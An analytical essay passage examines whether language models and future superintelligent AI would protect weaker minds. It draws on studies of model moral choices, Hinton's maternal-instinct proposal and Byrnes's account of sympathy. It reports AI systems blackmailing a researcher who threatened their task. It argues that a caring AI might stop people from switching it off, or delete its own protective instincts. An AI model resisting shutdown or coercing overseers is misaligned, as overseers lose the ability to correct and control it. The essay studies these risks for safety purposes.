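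Denial may matter more when it becomes a habit. Bastian and colleagues found that vegetarians rated a grazing animal's mind at 5.06, while meat eaters rated it at 4.30. That gap is more than three times the drop in ratings produced by mentioning the abattoir. The two groups differed in age and in where they took part, and seeing more mind in animals could have led some people to become vegetarian. But Bastian and colleagues also suggest that people who ease the same discomfort for years can develop a fixed view of animals and then feel little conflict.

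Seeing a being as able to feel is most likely to protect it when protection requires little sacrifice and the person deciding has little to gain from harming it. Potocka and Bielecki's participants met both conditions, since most didn't work with animals and their profits were imaginary. Potocka and Bielecki cite research finding that farmers, breeders and dog trainers, who do have money at stake, are more likely than the general public to commit or condone violence against animals.

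Other people's opinions can also restrain someone who would gain from mistreating a vulnerable being. Wieringa and colleagues found that a man who stabbed a robot seemed less kind and helpful towards others than one who looked after it, so cruelty can damage a reputation even when the victim is a machine. A superior mind might have no equals whose good opinion it needed. It would also judge what humans feel while standing to gain from our land or labour, like a farmer who sets his own animal welfare rules.

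## Do present AI systems favour weaker or stronger minds?

In the most relevant test so far, language models mostly favoured the stronger mind. They had to choose which of two dying patients should get the only dose of a medicine. Most chose whichever patient could think better, even when that meant saving a chimpanzee and letting a human die. People who faced the same choice tended to save the human.

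Language models learn from human writing, so if people's protectiveness towards infants and other weak creatures carries over to machines at all, it might well show up in these models' answers.

### One dose of medicine

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, put six dilemmas of this kind to seven models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. Each patient was a human or a chimpanzee with high or low cognitive capacity, and all could suffer equally. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times on a scale from 1 (definitely save the first patient) to 7 (definitely save the second), where 4 meant saving either was equally right. The human answers came from 296 Americans in an earlier study.

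| First patient | Second patient | Average of the seven models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable human | More capable chimpanzee | 5.73 | 2.65 |
| More capable human | Equally capable chimpanzee | 4.00 | 1.72 |
| Less capable human | Equally capable chimpanzee | 4.00 | 2.08 |
| More capable human | Less capable chimpanzee | 1.57 | 2.05 |
| More capable human | Less capable human | 1.95 | 3.24 |
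| More capable chimpanzee | Less capable chimpanzee | 1.72 | 2.89 |

People leaned towards the human in every choice between a human and a chimpanzee. The models showed no preference for either species when the two patients were equally capable, and all 700 of their answers to those two dilemmas were 4. When capacities differed, the models usually favoured the more capable patient, and more strongly than people did.

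The models differed in ways the averages don't show. In the dilemma between a less capable human and a more capable chimpanzee, DeepSeek-R1 gave the strongest possible preference for the chimpanzee all 50 times, and four other models averaged between 5.86 and 6.80. Claude and Llama always answered 4. Llama gave that answer to all six dilemmas, so it may have avoided choosing. But Claude favoured the more capable patient in the other unequal pairs, so being human seems to have made up for being less capable in its answers.

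Of these dilemmas, the choice between two humans is the closest to the comparison of Matthew and Chris, but the paper reports the result inconsistently. The appendix lists the less capable human first, which would mean that the low averages show the models favouring the weaker patient. According to the main text, they favoured the stronger one. This is probably correct, because models that save a chimpanzee for its greater ability are unlikely to prefer the less able of two humans. The table follows the main text.

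The results count against the hopeful argument, but they don't test typecasting itself. Typecasting predicts that a less capable being will seem to feel more, and these descriptions ruled that out by giving everyone the same capacity to suffer. If the descriptions didn't specify that capacity, a model might still attribute more feeling to the weaker patient.

Jotautaitė and colleagues also warn that mentioning cognitive capacity may have led the models to give it more weight. They propose testing whether models would favour a patient for a plainly irrelevant quality that the description drew attention to. The 700 identical answers add to this doubt, because a question that says two patients have identical capacities and offers "equally right" as an answer looks rather like an exam question. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) describes a similar "correct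 answer" effect in GPT-3.5, whose answers to some questions from *Many Labs 2* hardly varied.

### One human or a hundred pigs

The same seven models appeared to favour humans far more strongly in another test. Two boats are sinking, and there is time to save the passengers of only one. One boat carries a single human and the other carries 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs. Other versions reverse the numbers.

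Choosing to save one human over *x* animals adds log₂(2*x*) to the score, which gives 1, 2, 4.3 and 7.6 points for the four group sizes. Someone who always saves the human therefore scores 14.97.

| | Humans over dogs | Humans over pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models (lowest to highest) | 13.41 to 14.97 | 14.31 to 14.97 |
| American adults | 9.89 | 12.30 |
| American children aged 5 to 9 | 0.24 | 4.58 |

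The models nearly always saved one human, even over a hundred animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that this also comes from weighing cognitive capacity, since a model would normally rate a human's above a pig's. They add that a human's longer life and responsibilities to others could justify the choice.

If the models were responding to mental capacity, they must give it enormous weight, because even a hundred pigs did not outweigh one person. Such models might also favour a mind that exceeded ours by as much as ours exceeds a pig's, even at the expense of many humans. But the models may instead have followed a rule that human life comes first, and dropped it only when a question drew attention to the patients' abilities. That rule would protect humans much better. The boat dilemmas included no information about how well anyone could think, so the two tests together don't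 show which explanation is right.

How models treat dogs and pigs also depends on the question. With a dog in one boat and a pig in the other, the models were close to neutral, whereas adults and children favoured the dog. In another test, Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models, most of them also in the boat study, to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models went along with 59 percent of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, and objected to 95 percent of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. A pig's mind is the same in both tests, so the difference must come from custom rather than the animal's mental capacity.

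The models have never looked after a child or a dog, and presumably learn customary attitudes towards weaker minds from their training text. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) found that such text tends to present "higher" mental capabilities as valuable and animals as lacking minds. The training text also contains many philosophical arguments that species alone should not matter, which may be why the models treated equally capable humans and chimpanzees alike when most people did not.

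### The young, the old and the many

Researchers have also tested language models with the Moral Machine, an experiment that asks whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) summarises the human results, in which people tend to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) lists the nine comparisons, which also include sex, fitness, social status and obeying the law. Only the choice between humans and pets clearly sets a stronger mind against a weaker one, and those two also differ in species. Among humans, a preference for the young comes closest to favouring weaker minds, but a child also has more years left to lose.

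In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a small model was asked whether to divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. It recommended pulling the lever whether that person was elderly, a child, wealthy or had a criminal record. The number of lives at stake seems to have mattered more than age, although in some other versions the model gave no clear answer or chose to do nothing. Single answers from a small model are weak evidence, and the model never had to choose directly between the child and the elderly person.

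Some of these tests also force an answer. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) used 640 stories that varied the victims' age, status, fitness and number, and repeated the question up to ten times if a model refused or answered in the wrong format. Refusing to rank lives is also a moral position, and a common one among people, so this method may overstate how readily models rank lives. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "equal" or "depends", which seems fairer.

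### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to work out what models value from thousands of small choices. They described two states of the world, such as a number of people from some country being saved from a terminal illness, and asked which the model would prefer. It had to answer A or B. They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model prefers it, with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

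P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ converts the difference into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is one half. These utilities predicted choices that the researchers had held back, and did so better for larger models.

To compare lives, the researchers fitted a curve for each group, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of people saved. An exchange rate is the ratio between two numbers that give equal utility. If two groups have the same *a*, the rate is

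N₂/N₁ = exp((b₁ − b₂)/a).

GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some well-known people. The later conference version of Mazeika and colleagues' paper mentions exchange rates that favour AIs over animals.

That last result would fit a preference for stronger minds, but the ranking of individuals doesn't. Malala Yousafzai, who campaigns for girls' education, came first and Vladimir Putin last, which looks more like moral approval than respect for intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize in physics, ranked below the middle-class American. Neither the countries nor the individuals were chosen to differ in mental capacity, so the rates are weak evidence of how GPT-4o weighs it.

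The size of the exchange rates is also doubtful, because the less a model's choices depend on how many people are saved, the larger the rate looks, even if the model's preference between the groups hasn't changed. For example, if b₁ − b₂ is 2.3 in the formula, one life in the first group is worth about three in the second when *a* is 2, but ten when *a* is 1.

The wording of the question matters even more. The original asks which state of the world is preferable, without saying that choosing one group means the other will die. When a critic reran the test with GPT-4o and stated this explicitly, the rate of American to Japanese lives fell from about 6 to 1.7, and the rate of Christian to atheist lives fell from about 6 to 1.4. One of the researchers replied that they had meant to ask about states of the world, not about whom to rescue, and that the rates came much closer to 1 when models reasoned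 before answering.

Mazeika and colleagues checked that the rankings stayed much the same when they translated the questions, changed the punctuation or relabelled the options, but these checks did not remove the ambiguity about who would die. The researchers also acknowledge that models may start from different assumptions about the world, so utilities are not perfectly comparable between models.

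The evidence for GPT-4o's selfishness has a similar problem, because the question referred to the model as "you", and the model may have answered as if it were a person. The same critic found that a smaller version of GPT-4o valued extra years of healthy life for "you" much less once the wording made clear that "you" was an AI.

### Do the rankings affect what models do?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the same method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models ranked religions, countries and animal species by the lives they would save, and also ranked government policies. The rankings were consistent and correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices the researchers had held back.

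Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. The models wrote essays, grant proposals, translations and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing what a win would fund.

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
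|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome v. low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a special effort v. no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome v. no outcome | 40.5% |

The rankings made no detectable difference to the quality of the work. The test could detect changes in effort, since the models did better when told to and worse when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes don't show that a model has any motive to bring those outcomes about.

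This is reassuring about hidden ambitions, but a model can do harm without them. If a hospital let a model decide who gets a medicine, its choice would determine who lived, however little effort it put into its essays. Mazeika and colleagues also found that when models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, larger models more often chose the option they had ranked highest. The largest did so in more than 60 percent of cases.

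A model's opinion of someone and its decision about them can also differ from what people would expect. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), two patients need the same kidney, and one of them used to have a habit that damages health. About 68 percent of people gave the kidney to the other patient. The 19 model configurations in the study were less willing to hold the patient with the former habit accountable. An AI that is slow to blame people might be safer for humans, since people who do harm tend to lose both sympathy and moral standing. But the study may not show how models would treat people who harm them, because a patient who has given up a bad habit is easy to forgive and had never harmed the model.

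### What models think others feel

Nobody seems to have published a study in which a language model takes the 2007 mind survey or compares Matthew with Chris. Such a study would be cheap to run and would test whether models attribute greater feeling to less able minds, which the medicine dilemmas did not test.

The closest available evidence comes from Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. They gave three small models a questionnaire that rates how much mind various things have on a scale from 0 to 10, and compared the answers with those of 500 people. They also weakened the models' safety training by removing the internal signal that makes them refuse harmful requests.

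| | Models as released | Models with the signal removed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |

The released models gave animals much lower ratings for having a mind than people did, though their ratings of chatbots and technology agreed with people's. Kim and colleagues attribute the low ratings for animals to safety training, which discourages models from claiming to be conscious and seems to affect how they rate other beings too. But removing the signal from this training raised the ratings of almost everything, which brought the models closer to people on animals and further from them on chatbots and machines.

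The models rated human minds at about 7 before the change and 7.6 after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Training a model to deny its own feelings therefore did not noticeably make it deny that humans have them. However, the ratings combine thinking with feeling, so they can't show whether a model would see a less intelligent human as more or less sensitive, or neither.

In almost all of these tests, the model also had no stake in its choice between a human and a chimpanzee, or between people from two countries. People tend to see less mind in an animal when they expect to eat it. No published experiment seems to have tested for a similar effect in a language model, by giving it a goal that required harming a weaker being and then asking it how much that being could feel.

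## Would an AI with human social instincts see people as patients?

An AI might learn from human writing to see weaker beings as patients, but the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to build in something similar. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that AI needs "maternal instincts". He expects any smart AI agent to adopt the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, and he doubts that people can keep something much cleverer than themselves subservient. He chose motherhood because, he said, the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

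He has repeated the idea many times since. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he says in Rogelberg's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (2026). He doesn't know how to build such instincts, Entrepreneur reports, but thinks researchers have to work on it.

The maternal care Hinton proposes is different from typecasting. A mother cares about her baby without first working out that it lacks moral agency. If developers could give an AI the same attitude, it would care about people whether or not it thought they were responsible for their actions.

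A baby controls its mother only in a limited sense, though. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but it has no say in where the family lives. Hinton seems to accept this limit. According to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he thinks that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from us to get things done. So the proposal seems to offer at most safety and care, and people could still be overruled.

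### Guardrails, hormones and gender

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton was describing a simplified version of LeCun's own approach, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. LeCun would wire an AI so that it could act only to achieve the goals people gave it, within strict guardrails. These would include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He compares the guardrails to the instincts that evolution gave animals.

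The two proposals differ more than LeCun suggests. Hinton has given up on making AI subservient, while LeCun makes subservience a guardrail. LeCun's robot also doesn't need to see anyone as a patient to keep its knife still. That is an advantage in situations the rules cover, but someone has to think of each rule beforehand.

Hinton's example of a goal that goes wrong without the right rule is reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI given this task concludes that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one realises that people wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in. But understanding what people want doesn't make an AI care whether they get it. Hinton says of present systems that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them."

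The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that machines can't have maternal instincts because these depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack (as described in Boran, 2026, *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*). In his view, machines could at best simulate caring, and the simulation might stop when the incentives changed.

The biology may be more flexible than this suggests. Neuroscience News describes research in which animals without the receptor for oxytocin still bonded with their mates and young. Parental care seems to have evolved through more than one mechanism. But the animals still had bodies, brains and other hormones, so they are poor evidence that parental care could arise in a computer.

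An AI's lack of biology might also remove part of the threat. The philosopher Margaret Boden argues in *Robot says* that computers can't have needs, cravings or desires, and that this stands in the way of all-powerful AI. If she is right, an AI couldn't crave power over us, just as it couldn't love us. But the AI in Hinton's example gets rid of people without craving anything, because doing so serves its goal. If a machine can pursue a harmful goal without feelings, it can presumably pursue a protective one without them too.

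Thagard's point about incentives is harder to answer. Psychology Today's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* similarly argues that simulated emotions, unlike a mother's care, are often strategic. An AI that was kind because kindness got it deployed would have no reason to stay kind once nobody could withdraw it from use. Developers would need to know how it would behave then, but they can't safely test that.

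Other critics dislike the parental picture itself. Boran calls it sexist because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, asks whether a maternal instinct exists at all. Hinton could answer much of this by talking about parents or carers instead of mothers. Renaming the instinct wouldn't settle his deeper disagreement with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. According to Boran, she wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and a baby has very little agency, however well its parents look after it.

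Some writers reverse the roles. The psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests that people who want to align AI should learn from those who raise children, including grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends bringing up advanced AI in a way that supports its autonomy. It predicts that such systems would deceive people less and make better decisions in situations their training didn't cover. That prediction can be tested on present models, unlike Hinton's proposal. But this approach treats the AI as the vulnerable party, and gives little indication of how a mature AI would see us.

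### Whose baby?

Parental care is narrower than typecasting, which applies to strangers too, because parents care mainly about their own children.

In other mammals, helplessness often isn't enough to attract care. Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love* explains that in most species, females who have never given birth avoid or reject infants. After giving birth, they at first look after any infant of their species. In some species, the mother then learns to recognise her own young and becomes attached to them in particular. Bianca Jones Marlin, in *SciCafe*, describes the same change in mice. When a pup that has left the nest cries, a mother mouse fetches it, while a virgin female who hears the same cries ignores it and sometimes eats it.

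Humans are less selective. *Love, lust, and physical intimacy* says that human infants draw out care because they are helpless, and that people without children will protect a stranger's baby. LeCun similarly thinks people nurture helpless or cute animals as a side effect of parental instinct, even animals they might otherwise eat. That people might otherwise eat them suggests the instinct may not protect weaker beings reliably.

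The big advantage of narrow care is that it can be very strong. Parents give up sleep, money and sometimes their lives for their children, while participants in typecasting experiments give up almost nothing when they sympathize with a stranger. Hinton needs the AI to feel as strongly about eight billion people as a mother does about one or two. If developers made an AI care that strongly but only about some people, it might be devoted to its owner, or to the citizens of one country, in ways that harm everyone else. Hinton hopes that countries will cooperate on this, since they all want AI that supports people and doesn't replace them, but they may agree less about which people it should support.

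### Sympathy as a reward signal

Neither Hinton nor LeCun says how an instinct to care would work inside a mind. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that learns the way the brain does, has tried to explain this. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), he starts by dividing the brain into two parts. One part, including the cortex, learns about the world from scratch. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn machinery that sends reward signals, which make whatever a person is doing or thinking seem good or bad.

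The difficulty is that the inborn part doesn't know what a friend is, or a funeral. It somehow has to respond to a thought such as "Zoe is miserable", which exists only as a pattern that the other part has learned. Byrnes suggests that the brain manages this in four steps:

1. Inborn detectors respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking. They turn on a signal that means, roughly, "thinking of a member of my own species".
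2. The brain learns to predict this signal from other thoughts, so that thinking about an absent friend can turn it on too. In the same way, people who fear spiders get nervous when somebody tells them that one is behind them.
3. While the signal is on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. If the idea of stress comes to mind at that moment, it is probably Zoe's stress. The brain has already learned from its own experience which ideas go with feeling bad, so it can read her state in the same way.
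4. The apparent feeling then produces a reward. Its direction depends on whether Zoe seems like a friend or an enemy, and its strength on how much seems to be at stake in dealing with her.

Leaving out a good deal of detail, the result is roughly a product:

reward = *c* × *s* × *f* × *p*

Here *c* is 1 if the observer registers a person and 0 if not, *s* is how important the person seems, *f* runs from 1 for a friend to −1 for an enemy, and *p* is how good or bad the person seems to feel. A negative reward is unpleasant, so it gives the observer a reason to help.

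Byrnes is sure of the inborn detectors and the learned predictions, but he calls his account of compassion much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". The formula is therefore better treated as a way to organise the question than as a finding about the brain.

The formula doesn't include intelligence. Byrnes thinks social instincts of this kind can respond directly only to what someone seems to feel, not to what they think or see. If so, an AI with human-like sympathy wouldn't care less about us just because we reason badly, which removes part of the worry, but it wouldn't care more either. Typecasting would help us only if our lack of responsibility made us seem to feel more, which would increase *p*.

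### Five ways for sympathy to fail

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) calls the resulting signal "Sympathy Reward" and lists five ways it can fail to respond to suffering. The table applies the formula to a person in serious pain, using invented numbers.

| What the observer does | *c* | *s* | *f* | *p* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds normally to a friend | 1 | 1 | 1 | −8 | −8 |
| Doesn't think about the person | 0 | 1 | 1 | −8 | 0 |
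| Doesn't register the person as a person | 0 | 1 | 1 | −8 | 0 |
| Sees an enemy | 1 | 1 | −1 | −8 | +8 |
| Sees someone unimportant | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | −8 | −0.8 |
| Thinks the person is doing fine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Because the factors multiply, one failure is enough to remove nearly all the sympathy. Any of these failures could occur in a far more capable mind looking at humans.

**Inattention.** People who build a house seldom think about the ants underneath it. An AI that ran a power grid might similarly go for years without thinking about any particular person, even if it didn't have a low opinion of humans. Evolution seems to have reduced inattention in mothers partly by making them listen. According to *On oxytocin sensitive neurons in auditory cortex*, oxytocin generally makes mother mice more likely to pay attention to sounds. Developers might similarly make an AI consider who each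 plan would affect. An AI that could run thousands of copies of itself would also have more attention to spare than a tired human nurse.

Byrnes thinks someone can fail to register another person as a person when they look at the person's deformities and not the face, or see the person as an automaton. An AI would encounter most people as text, payments and sensor readings, with no face to respond to. The circuit behind human social instincts also responds to members of one's own species, so a faithful copy in an AI could respond to other AIs instead of humans. Developers would have to make it respond to humans deliberately. A far more capable AI could also predict much of what we do, which might make us look like machinery. But predicting behavior doesn't always have this effect, since parents can predict that a hungry baby will cry and still believe that it feels hunger.

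**Seeing someone as an enemy** is the only one of the five that makes their suffering attractive, because it changes the reward from negative to positive. Byrnes suspects that we come to see people as friends partly because good things happen when they are around. An AI that relied on humans for electricity and repairs might see us as friends for that reason, but the reason would disappear when robots took over the repairs.

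Byrnes feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but reacts more strongly to his boss's feelings because more depends on them. People who could neither help nor harm an AI would be in the neighbour's position at best. If humans keep enough power to matter to the AI, it may see us as a threat, and if we lose that power, it may hardly notice how we feel. Infants avoid both problems because they are harmless and yet matter enormously to their parents. Hinton's proposal can be read as an attempt to put humans in that unusual position.

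An AI with human social instincts might misjudge how someone is doing. According to Byrnes, people learn to recognise misery partly by being miserable, and an AI that had never been hungry or hurt would lack that experience. Developers could train it on human descriptions and recordings, but people often hide pain, and some can't describe it. Byrnes also notes that people tend to want for others what they would like for themselves. An AI that liked solving puzzles above all else might therefore think a lonely pensioner was doing very well because they had a book of crosswords.

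Greater intelligence should help most with misjudgment, because it is the only failure that is plainly a factual mistake. The others needn't involve a mistake, since humans might really threaten an AI's plans or be unimportant to them.

People also have a motive to avoid feeling sympathy. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, and looking away ends the unpleasantness as surely as helping does, usually with less effort. Byrnes thinks people use the other failures of sympathy for the same purpose, by persuading themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, or actually fine. The students who saw less mind in a cow when they were about to eat beef may have been doing something similar. A more intelligent mind would probably be better at inventing such excuses, though it might also be better at recognizing them as excuses.

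Byrnes asks why anyone ever keeps looking. Part of his answer is that anxiety holds our attention on bad things whether we like it or not. Another part is "Approval Reward", the pleasure of being liked and admired. Imagining ourselves as compassionate feels good because other people would admire it.

### Too much sympathy

Sympathy can also go to the wrong things. Byrnes gives a silly example, a campaign for the welfare of teddy bears, and a real one, Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help a chatbot called LaMDA. An AI that sympathized too easily might give toys or simple programs resources that people needed.

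Sympathy alone can be dangerous even when it goes to the right people, because it is concern for how they feel, not for what they want. Byrnes says it gives us some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink, or to put people into a machine that simulates a happy life, against their wishes. Most of us don't want to do these things, which he attributes mostly to Approval Reward. An AI with sympathy and nothing to balance it would see people as patients in almost the medical sense, and might not ask for their consent.

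Byrnes has wavered on whether approval could restrain an AI far more powerful than everyone around it. On the pessimistic view, people behave well partly because there is always some chance of being caught, and a superintelligence could reduce that chance to almost zero and get all the admiration it wanted by brainwashing people. On the optimistic view, people care about the opinion of observers they could never manipulate, such as Jesus or a cartoon character, and many take pride in being honest when nobody would find out. Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly humble despite holding great power in Singapore for thirty years. But Lee still lived among people who could judge him, and Byrnes grants that his power wasn't absolute. He concludes that decency can survive extreme inequality of power, but only if the mind develops in the right way, which wouldn't happen automatically.

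### Can findings about people carry over to an AI?

Even if developers gave an AI something like human social instincts, there are several reasons to doubt that it would respond to us the way participants in the typecasting experiments responded to Matthew or to the child cut by glass.

Those participants were humans judging other humans, and they had nothing to gain from the people they judged. A superior mind would be judging beings it could exploit or push aside. The best reply relies on the contrast effect, in which the science teacher seemed more sensitive to pain when he sat beside a heroic pilot. A mind that saw itself as the agent in every situation might see everyone else as a patient by comparison. Humans wouldn't have to do anything to cause this, and the effect might grow as the AI became more capable.

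The reply is ingenious, but the AI would be in the pilot's position, not an onlooker's. Farmers are also far more capable than pigs, and that contrast hasn't led them to give pigs much protection.

A defender might answer that an AI would want less from us than we want from pigs. It wouldn't eat us, and if it had good robots it wouldn't need our labour, so it would have one less motive to play down our feelings. But people could still be in its way, as in Hinton's carbon dioxide example. The studies of meat eaters looked at animals that people wanted to use, so they don't show whether people also see less mind in a being that merely obstructs them. Hinton thinks a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it, but how reassuring that is depends on the task.

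### The hand on the switch

An AI may see humans who can switch it off more as agents or threats than as patients. Typecasting would then make it less inclined to protect us, as would the tendency to withdraw protection from anyone who seems harmful. There are already signs of this problem. Ma reports Hinton's remark that AI systems have tried to blackmail a researcher who seemed to threaten their task.

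One reply is that people would pose less of a threat to the AI as its advantage over them grew. Parents don't see a toddler who bites as a dangerous opponent. If that is right, the worst period would be when an AI could already resist us but we could still stop it. The AI would have to pass through that period before it reached the safer one.

Another reply is that an off switch threatens an AI only if the AI cares about staying on. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) quotes Hinton's requirement that the AI care about us more than about itself. Such an AI would have little reason to see people as enemies, just as a mother who would die for her child has little reason to see the child as one.

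But selfless care doesn't remove the motive to stay alive, since a mother must be alive to protect her children. An AI that cared about us deeply, and thought we would be worse off without it, would have an unselfish reason to stop us from switching it off. As typecasting would predict, it might see a person reaching for the switch much as a parent sees a toddler reaching for a hot stove. That is better than seeing the person as an enemy, but the AI would still keep them from using the switch.

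### Would it believe that we feel?

An AI might also doubt that humans feel very much. It would know that a machine can write movingly about grief after reading enough about it, and might wonder whether people do the same. But the first people to write about grief had no earlier writing to copy, and babies cry before they can read. An AI that knew our history and physiology would have good evidence that humans feel pain and don't just talk about it. Even small language models trained not to claim feelings rated human minds highly.

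Byrnes's account suggests another reply, that people can feel sympathy without first deciding whether its object is conscious. They respond to a crying face before they have thought about it, and some feel sorry for a robot even though they are certain it feels nothing. Developers could aim to give an AI the same kind of response to human distress, so that its sympathy would depend less on its opinions about consciousness.

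The weakness of this plan is that people sometimes try to overcome reactions they think are mistaken. Someone who learns that house spiders are harmless may try to stop flinching at them. Similarly, an AI that concluded on reflection that our suffering didn't matter much could try to overcome its sympathy for us. So built-in sympathy would protect us for longer if the AI also endorsed it.

### Instincts that don't match ours

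The last difficulty is that engineered instincts may turn out unlike human ones. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Hinton himself says developers are creating "alien beings". Byrnes points out that human drives have always developed in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed. The same drives might produce quite different behaviour in a machine without these.

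A close match may not be desirable, though. Byrnes thinks that people also have drives to enjoy their enemies' suffering and to pick fights with them, and he would leave both out of an AI. Without them, *f* could fall to zero but not below it, so the AI might ignore the pain of people it saw as enemies but wouldn't enjoy it. If developers could choose which instincts to include, they could aim for an AI kinder than the average person, but nobody can currently choose with anything like that precision.

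Even if developers gave an AI protective instincts, it might later change them. In 2025 Hinton argued that most AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. By October 2026 he sounded less certain. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would last in a system that can modify its own code.

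Hinton's 2025 argument works if the AI wants people to be well. It would then see that it would look after them less without the instinct, so it would leave the instinct alone. The argument fails if the AI only wants to avoid the unpleasant signal that our suffering causes, because deleting the signal would achieve that. Human parents seem to have both motives. Many parents kept awake by a crying baby would gladly use earplugs for an hour while someone else took over, but few would take a pill that stopped them from caring whether the baby cried.

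*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* tries to deal with this by having a neural network learn to care and then freezing what it has learned, so that the network's own reward can no longer change it. That would remove one incentive to stop caring, but it would also preserve any mistakes in what the network had learned, including mistakes about which beings count as people and what is good for them.
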